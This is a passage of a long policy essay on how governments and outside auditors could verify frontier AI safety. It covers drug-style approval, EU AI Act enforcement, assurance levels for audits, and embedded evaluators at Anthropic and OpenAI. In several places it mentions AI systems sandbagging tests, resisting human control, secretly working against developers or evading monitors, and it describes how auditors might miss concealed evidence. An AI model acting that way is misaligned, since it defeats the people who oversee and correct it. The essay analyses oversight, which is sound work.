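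The burden of proof can be very heavy, however. Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car requires fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence. If fatal accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). At the permitted rate, that chance falls below 5% only after about 265 million miles, so even a developer with no fatal accidents would need to drive that far. One fatal accident would raise the figure to about 420 million. Tutt's agency could reduce this burden with conditional approval, for example by allowing a system on highways only. But developers would need permission to put cars on the road to collect the evidence, so an approval law also needs rules for trials.

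Under the 1938 drug statute, American doctors could give an unapproved drug to any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. Thalidomide's American maker distributed tens of thousands of doses this way, and Congress later tightened the rules on trials. An AI law that applied only at release would have a similar gap. It would not have covered the summer's attacks by AI agents, which happened while companies were still testing the agents. The agency would also need authority over testing and use inside the company.

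The FDA has a mixed record. *The Fall of FDA Review* (Aaron, 2023) describes an agency in crisis that oversees a quarter of the American economy and is attacked almost daily by investigators, journalists and scholars. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, warns that FDA-style oversight of AI could produce "check-box certification", distract from existing enforcement powers and give companies openings to capture the regulator.

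Drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since the 1990s. But a drug maker that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. This suggests that a public reviewer's main advantage over competing verifiers is that the company cannot choose a different reviewer.

### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers decide when to release general-purpose models and don't need approval, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also evaluate their models, partly by attacking them, but can use their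 own staff to do this.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could be important while evaluators are scarce.

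*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company outside the code must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It can also order the developer to correct a fault. Stan adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

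The Commission began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, though Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set covered the security of models, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but a commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

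Such requests are a preliminary step, and companies' answers to them are self-reported. Officials could still use the answers to learn which companies have used outside evaluators and which have claimed an exception. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

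### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes have more experience of testing than the AI Office but less authority. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. It tests the most advanced models, preferably before release, to find out what they can do and how people might misuse them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

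The institute tests models by agreement with their developers, most of which are American. In 2026 it briefly lost early access after the Trump administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others not to share new models with it before release. The administration reversed that request in October, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Anthropic had earlier kept the latest version of its Mythos model from the institute without explanation. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, welcomed the reversal but admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

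The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that its first agreements with the two companies, in August 2024, were memoranda with no legal force. In 2026 CAISI renegotiated those agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than forty evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

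CAISI's testers often receive a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across government can take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This gives CAISI an advantage over private verifiers, because judging whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate may require secrets that a government would not give to a commercial firm.

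If CAISI finds a serious fault, it can tell the developer and other agencies. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI is part of, describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". The agreements do not require a developer to fix the fault or delay the release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, because Congress has not passed the bills that would provide it.

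A bad test result can be useful to the government that finds it, because officials can prepare for what the model can do. Narayan said that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, and that officials were working to patch them faster. But such preparation helps government departments more than the companies, hospitals and households that are also exposed to the model.

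The US government has other ways to stop a model. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the early summer of 2026 showed that the government could switch off a leading model overnight. This is a stronger power than the AI Office has yet used, but the government used it without the predictable procedure that makes drug approval tolerable to manufacturers. A company applying to the FDA knows roughly what evidence it needs and can plan for a delay.

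In response, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the laboratories would fund and the government would oversee, with independent experts holding a majority on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to thirty days of review before release. Once the method had been shown to work, models would have to pass the review before they could enter the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan. Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation.

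Hassabis's body would depend on the industry's money and, at first, on its cooperation. Even an assessor with pooled funding could be reluctant to impose a rule that all the companies dislike. A public agency could impose the rule anyway, if Congress had given it the authority and the administration in office supported it.

In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Companies that broke its rules would face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A large developer might simply pay the penalties and continue, since a violation lasting a year would cost it at most about $91 million. The power to withhold approval would be a stronger deterrent, because the developer could not sell the model at all.

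### What nearly thirty governments asked for

The joint statement on independent evaluation began with Norway and Finland. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text of 21 September and names leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. Support later grew to nearly thirty countries.

The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Evaluators must be qualified and have enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific help and trusted evaluation. United Nations members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring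 states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The request for mandatory testing is weaker than it looks because it is addressed to companies. A developer that makes a test mandatory in its own protocol takes on no legal duty and can rewrite the protocol. The signatories also leave open whether the evaluators should be public or private, and what should happen to a model that fails. The proposed institution could call governments to a meeting, but the statement gives it no power to stop a release. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding and that neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. Most of the developers it concerns are in those two countries.

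A smaller group went further in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Those authorities would oversee models throughout their life, with help from independent evaluators. They would also decide what counts as safe, a question the September statement left open.

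But the paragraph on developers' duties is much softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. The signatories made a more practical promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format. If they keep it, outsiders could compare one government's results with another's and notice an institute that was too lenient.

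These agreements may be more useful as preparation for national laws than as laws themselves. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluation will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, was more hopeful that mid-sized countries could join California and use their combined markets to influence the largest companies.

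### Whether a public body would be too small or too slow

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to keep up with companies that have far more engineers and can offer higher salaries. An understaffed regulator may end up only reading the developer's own tests and checking that the paperwork is in order, the outcome the AI Now Institute feared.

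Governments can reduce the problem by choosing their targets. Touzet wants regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the AI Office can also call on a panel of sixty independent experts. Tutt argued that one national agency could bring together more talent than fifty states or ten separate agencies. The shortage would hurt private verifiers at least as much, since several competing firms would need to hire from the same small group.

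Speed is a harder problem. A year's delay spared many American families from thalidomide, but it would make an AI model obsolete. Developers would find Hassabis's thirty days easier to accept, but the law would have to specify what happens if the testers are still unsure when the time runs out. Letting the developer release the model would shift the burden of proof back to the government, while blocking the release would mean that reviews could take longer than thirty days.

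Models also change after release, and an agency that reviewed every small update would soon have a backlog. It would have to exempt minor changes and decide in advance which changes count as major, such as adding a new tool or training the model further in dangerous subjects. Developers would have a reason to describe large changes as small ones. The agency would therefore need some power to inspect models between approvals, or it would know only about the version it had tested.

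### Political control

Government testers answer to voters through politicians, who may have aims other than safety. In the United States, Collin Burns lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower safeguards on autonomous weapons. A government that wants fewer safeguards in one contract may not judge other safeguards impartially.

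Secrecy makes such conflicts harder to see. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it in September. There are good reasons to keep individual test questions secret, but without a public standard, voters cannot tell whether officials have treated two companies alike.

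The European Commission may hesitate to restrict an American model, even when its own testers recommend it, if it expects trade retaliation. When the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a separate law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences.

The usual remedy is an independent agency. Politicians cannot easily dismiss its leaders, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Tutt favoured this, though he noted that American courts had begun to question how far Congress may protect agency heads from dismissal by the president. Officials who are harder to dismiss are also less accountable to voters. A reasonable compromise is for elected politicians to set the safety standard in public and for protected officials to apply it to particular models. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has this arrangement, because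 no legislature has given either of them a standard to enforce.

### The missing pass mark

Self-driving cars and hiring software each have one job, so Tutt could define measurable standards for them. He could state a car's pass mark in accidents per mile, and his sample standard for hiring software requires that its preferred candidates not under-represent any protected group by more than 20%. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts letters, and its developer cannot list all the uses customers will find. Requiring it to be safe for its intended use therefore has no clear meaning.

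An acceptable failure rate is hard to choose even for one danger. Suppose the agency decided that a model may help with weapons in fewer than one in a million harmful requests. It would have to justify that limit over one in ten million. By the same arithmetic as for the cars, testers would need about three million requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model met the one-in-a-million limit. The result would hold only if those requests resembled the ones real attackers make.

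One response is to examine only a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe and leave everything else to ordinary law. Hassabis would test for cyberattacks, biological risks and deception, and the White House framework covers hacking. For each ability, the agency could compare the new model with what people can already do without it, and refuse approval if the model made an attack much easier. It would have to fix that baseline in advance, because if it compared each model only with the previous one, small increases in ability could add up to a large one without any model failing.

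An agency can also refuse a model without a precise pass mark if the developer's evidence does not support its claims, as the FDA did with thalidomide. For example, the company might have tested an older version, or stopped testing when the first safeguards failed. Officials would need to publish their reasons, or developers would fairly complain that they could not know what to prove. The review would not catch faults that the best available tests cannot find, but it would stop a developer from releasing a model just because nobody had looked closely enough to find a fault.

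## The case for auditors with deep access inside AI companies

Officials who test a finished model see only what its developer gives them. They don't see the evidence of how carefully the company made it, such as test runs that went badly, arguments over the release date, and versions that nobody outside the company has used. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine that evidence inside the company and publish their conclusions.

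Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and have since made agreements to send staff into AI companies. They stand to gain from more auditing, but they also know how little evaluators usually get to see.

They give the main role to private auditors partly because governments are short of experts. They also want to spread power over AI among several institutions, since the state will already regulate companies, enforce the rules and run national security policy. They would have the auditors supervised by a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI non-profit could pay more than the government does, fine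 careless auditors and revoke their accreditation.

### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues think a developer that people distrust cannot earn trust just by publishing more about its models, because a responsible company has good reasons to keep many of the important details secret. A full description of the filters that block questions about weapons would help people get around them. The questions and answers in a biosecurity test may be dangerous in themselves. Records of how the company trained a model, and how much computing power it used, would help its competitors.

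Most readers could not use these details anyway. Suppose a company reports that its model failed 12 of 40 virology tasks. To interpret that result, a reader needs to know whether the tasks resemble real laboratory work, whether the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, and whether customers will use the same version. Few people outside the field could judge this, even with all the files.

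Accounting has a similar problem. Investors don't read a company's invoices, so they rely on an auditor who has read a sample of them and signed an opinion. Under the proposal for AI, an AI company's board and, in some cases, its regulators would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company. This helps only if the auditor can see enough to find a serious fault and is free to report it, so a company can ruin an audit by restricting the auditor's access or its freedom to report. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the missing information is unfavourable, as they say auditors in other fields already do.

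### What the auditor should examine

An audit should cover four kinds of risk. People may misuse a model for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. A model may behave in ways that nobody intended, from deleting a customer's files to resisting human control. Attackers may steal or tamper with a model's weights or its users' data. Ordinary use can also lead to harm, for example when someone becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

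Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered all of them except minor harms and incidents involving narrower systems, such as self-driving cars. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI, to concentrate on harms traceable to a company's actions. Their list is still broader than the transparency statutes in California and New York, which do not cover emotional dependence and similar harms. An auditor who checked only compliance with those statutes would not look for these harms.

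For each risk, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares the company's practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice.

An auditor should assess the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a public chatbot refuses to help with weapons. The company may still use an internal research version without safeguards, which she never saw, or loosen a filter a week after she leaves. A user may split a weapons project into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. The company may also protect its stored weights badly, so that a thief could copy the model and run it without any filters. This last danger is realistic, since thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier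 developers.

The auditor therefore needs to look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of the company's chip use could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews could show who wrote a reassuring document and under what pressure, or that staff tend to cut corners near a deadline.

### The four assurance levels

Few audits will examine all of this, so Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

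| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one model; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Part of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; incident and decision records; staff from several departments | That her samples are representative and the company is not deceiving her | About $1 million or more |
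| AAL-3, high assurance | Years | The internal workings of every model; training data; internal messages about safety; any decision she asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and buildings, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a way to cheat that is unknown even to well-funded experts | Several million dollars a year |

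AAL-1 describes the best work that evaluators had done by the end of 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is among the first examples. Anthropic had argued that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of this argument, but for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

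An audit at this level can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policies and its documents. An AAL-2 audit can also expose carelessness and selective reporting. At AAL-3, an auditor could detect most concealment, including large secret training runs. But someone who believes the company would cheat whenever it could should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and would need AAL-4 instead. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary for checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

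For now they recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### One claim at two levels

Take again the company that announces that its new model refuses to help anyone build a weapon.

At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks and can send requests to several versions of the model. She runs her own private set of 500 requests, and the model refuses 490. When she turns off the filters that screen requests and answers, it refuses only 350, so she knows that much of the protection comes from the filters. The company also gives her an organisation chart, a description of its safeguards and a signed statement about how it trained the model.

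An auditor who tests a model from outside for three weeks can report that she found no evidence that it reliably helps people build weapons while its filters are on. But she has only the company's word that customers get the same model and filters. She doesn't know whether the company's own tests went worse than hers, or whether a more skilled attacker would have succeeded.

At AAL-2, she has several months and can check much of this herself. She compares statistical patterns in the answers to confirm that the model on sale is the one she tested. She removes every safeguard and looks for signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly in tests. She repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of the decision to release the model, and asks safety, security and product staff whether the company followed its written rules.

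An auditor with deep access can assess the company's conduct as well as the model's answers. She might report that she reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release procedure. If managers had published only the favourable tests, she would have a reasonable chance of finding out.

The auditor has only a chance of finding omitted results, because she works from samples. Suppose the company has records of forty test runs and left two bad ones out of its published results. If she checks eight of the forty at random, the probability that she misses both is (32 × 31)/(40 × 39), or about 64%. Checking twenty would reduce it to about 24%. Both figures assume that the company showed her a complete list. If someone had deleted the two bad runs before she arrived, no sample would include them, and she would need an AAL-3 audit to have a good chance of learning that they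 had existed.

### Why the higher levels are not ready

An AAL-3 auditor has to know that nothing important is missing from what the company gives her. This is much harder than checking the material she receives, because a small act can have large consequences. An employee could disable a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers and accounting for all the computing power a company uses. If an auditor knows how much work the company's chips could have done and matches nearly all of it to known projects, the unexplained remainder limits the size of any secret training run. But tracking computing power this closely is technically difficult, and a small remainder could still hide a modest run.

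Auditors also need information that companies need to keep secret. Countries that inspect one another's weapons under arms control treaties have the same problem. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that could let a company prove that its model has a certain property without revealing anything else about it, including its weights. These proofs still need too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have instead tried using secure hardware to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

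Audits are also hard to keep up to date. Constant automatic monitoring would help, but the equipment must not leak secrets or give outsiders a way into the company's systems.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at the earliest, and only if serious investment began soon. They also suggested giving auditors desks inside the company and the same information as employees, as a low-tech way to keep up with constant change. The United States already does this at its largest banks and at nuclear power plants.

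### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was the first of the two leading developers to give outside auditors deep access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and do not need the bank's permission.

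METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

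OpenAI's initial terms were more restrictive. In June 2026 it gave METR roughly AAL-1 access: its GPT-5.6 Sol model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited chain of thought. But METR (2026) noted at the top of its results that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish the post.

Between 21 July and 11 August, OpenAI tried a closer arrangement in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report,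 while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The researchers found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, though neither group has verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will check four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its work. Transluce will judge whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs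 after training are good enough, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

The table compares the main terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, after a promise of permanent access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the task |
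| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture | Apollo: anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce: people whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute them | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
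| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: nothing about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire: findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none |

Some of the limits are less strict than they look. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR because the evaluators may also work with its rivals. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. METR must also keep the team's work from METR researchers who work on other Anthropic projects. At OpenAI, METR can decide what to look for within the chosen training run and how to test it. Auditors need this freedom to find problems nobody expected.

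### Talking to employees

The two companies differ most in whom the evaluators may talk to. Employees know which test everyone distrusts and which incident never reached a written report, and an outsider may not know enough to ask. Anthropic's employees can tell METR about such things during ordinary work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's instruction to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risk.

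At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to people on an approved list. If any other employee contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it hard for an engineer who isn't on the list to report a problem to Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

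Apollo is also restricted in publishing what OpenAI employees tell it: OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must be able to establish it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes this condition from Apollo's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. There is a fair reason for it, since one employee's account may be wrong. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to evade its monitors and that the records no longer exist. Apollo could not prove this from documents, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then tell the public that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

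### What the public gets to read

Neither company gives evaluators complete freedom to publish. Before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over publication because they worried about exposing trade secrets. Anthropic later relaxed its position. It told METR that Anthropic could require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, and that METR could say publicly whether it thought each redaction was justified.

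OpenAI's terms for Apollo are better on this point than those of its summer pilot. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable, though it can still restrict the supporting evidence that Apollo makes public. If it does, readers could not check Apollo's conclusion. A regulator who received the full report, as Brundage and colleagues propose for some cases, could judge whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion.

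Even narrow redactions can remove useful information. In a separate project that started before the embedded team, METR used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to study how fast the company was improving its models. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled in a year and believed that AI itself was a large part of the reason. The redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, but the public still learned something important that it could hardly have learned from outside the company. A co-founder of Anthropic said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

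METR accepts no payment for this work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's donors as individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But AI companies do give METR model access and computing tokens, which it also uses for its own research.

### How much assurance these arrangements give

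METR's position at Anthropic has several features of a high-assurance audit. Its team has no short deadline, sees internal information as it appears, and takes no money from the company. But Brundage and colleagues would also require several accredited auditors, full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision. METR lacks at least some of these, so its team could more realistically reach AAL-2.

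The team's small size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They would receive as many risk reviews, incident reports and test results as employees do, while trying to design their own tests. He would treat their findings as results from a pilot.

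METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If access grows faster than the number of people who can use it, evaluators will have to rely on such agents or leave much of the material unread.

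OpenAI's programme has more organisations but gives each a narrower task. Apollo's access to training data and unreleased models goes beyond AAL-1, and four months would be long enough for an AAL-2 audit. But AAL-2 also requires a broader review of the company, including interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. Four separate projects don't provide that unless somebody is responsible for what they leave out. Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a lead auditor, who would coordinate the specialists and be accountable for the whole audit.

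thezvi identifies the most important gap, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, with the Hugging Face attack as its example. Such a review would be especially useful now. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted that attack as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

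### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers say the November terms fall far short. Employees don't usually need the company's approval to speak to most colleagues, and the assessors have narrow tasks and no access to Slack. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access while he worked there. thezvi quotes him as saying he asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all when Altman had already made a public commitment, and that nobody had a good answer.

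OpenAI's announcement supports part of the complaint. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first task is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mother Jones notes that METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added in its statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

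The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Standards are lacking, and a first trial can reasonably start small, but he had promised a level of access that needed no new standard, because OpenAI already knows what its employees can see. Anthropic had put similar access into practice a month earlier, without those standards either. Still, OpenAI's assessors are credible and their projects are worth doing. A better test will come in 2027, when the first projects end and OpenAI has to decide whether to widen them.

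### The White House Accord

According to ITPro, OpenAI wrote that the programme's assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are familiar from corporate accounting, where managers set up checks on their own work, an outsider examines the checks, and directors receive the results.

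The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also appears to let the companies decide how deep the audit goes. Anthropic lets six evaluators work much like its own staff, while OpenAI counts short projects with approved employees towards the same commitment. thezvi finds it plausible that these projects count. If both arrangements are acceptable, the signatories have not settled how much auditors must see, whom they may question or what they may publish.

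Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels could fill part of this gap. If the signatories had promised an AAL-2 audit every year, outsiders would know roughly what access to expect and could tell when a company gave less. They would still need a public standard for how safe a model has to be, and a law to stop a company from ending the audits when an auditor finds something embarrassing.

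## The case for building models that are trustworthy by design

Even an auditor who could read every document in an AI company would be studying choices that other people had already made. If she found that a model could help someone build a weapon, its developer would have to remove that ability, which engineers usually can't do by correcting a few lines of code, as they might in ordinary software. Those who favour trustworthy design would rather avoid creating such faults.

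Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent advocate of designing AI to be safe from the start. The title of his London Futurists podcast interview, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, sums up this position. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) calls the usual aim of making AI safe a "conceptual trap". Researchers who accept it wait for a finished system and then try to tame it, which he compares to making the contents of an alien spaceship safe for humanity. He wants systems that are "safe by construction", which would not need testing if the builders had done their job.

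AI companies complain that regulators ask for assurances nobody can give. Russell replies that the companies caused this problem by choosing a technology that nobody can make confident statements about. He imagines an aircraft industry that bred larger and larger birds instead of building machines, then lobbied against the aviation regulator because it wanted proof that the birds would not eat the passengers.

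Russell wants regulation that would require a developer to prove that its system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

No general-purpose model meets that standard today. Researchers are working towards it by building models that people can read, choosing what models learn from, designing systems that have no goals, and proving limits on what a system can do.

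### Models that people can read

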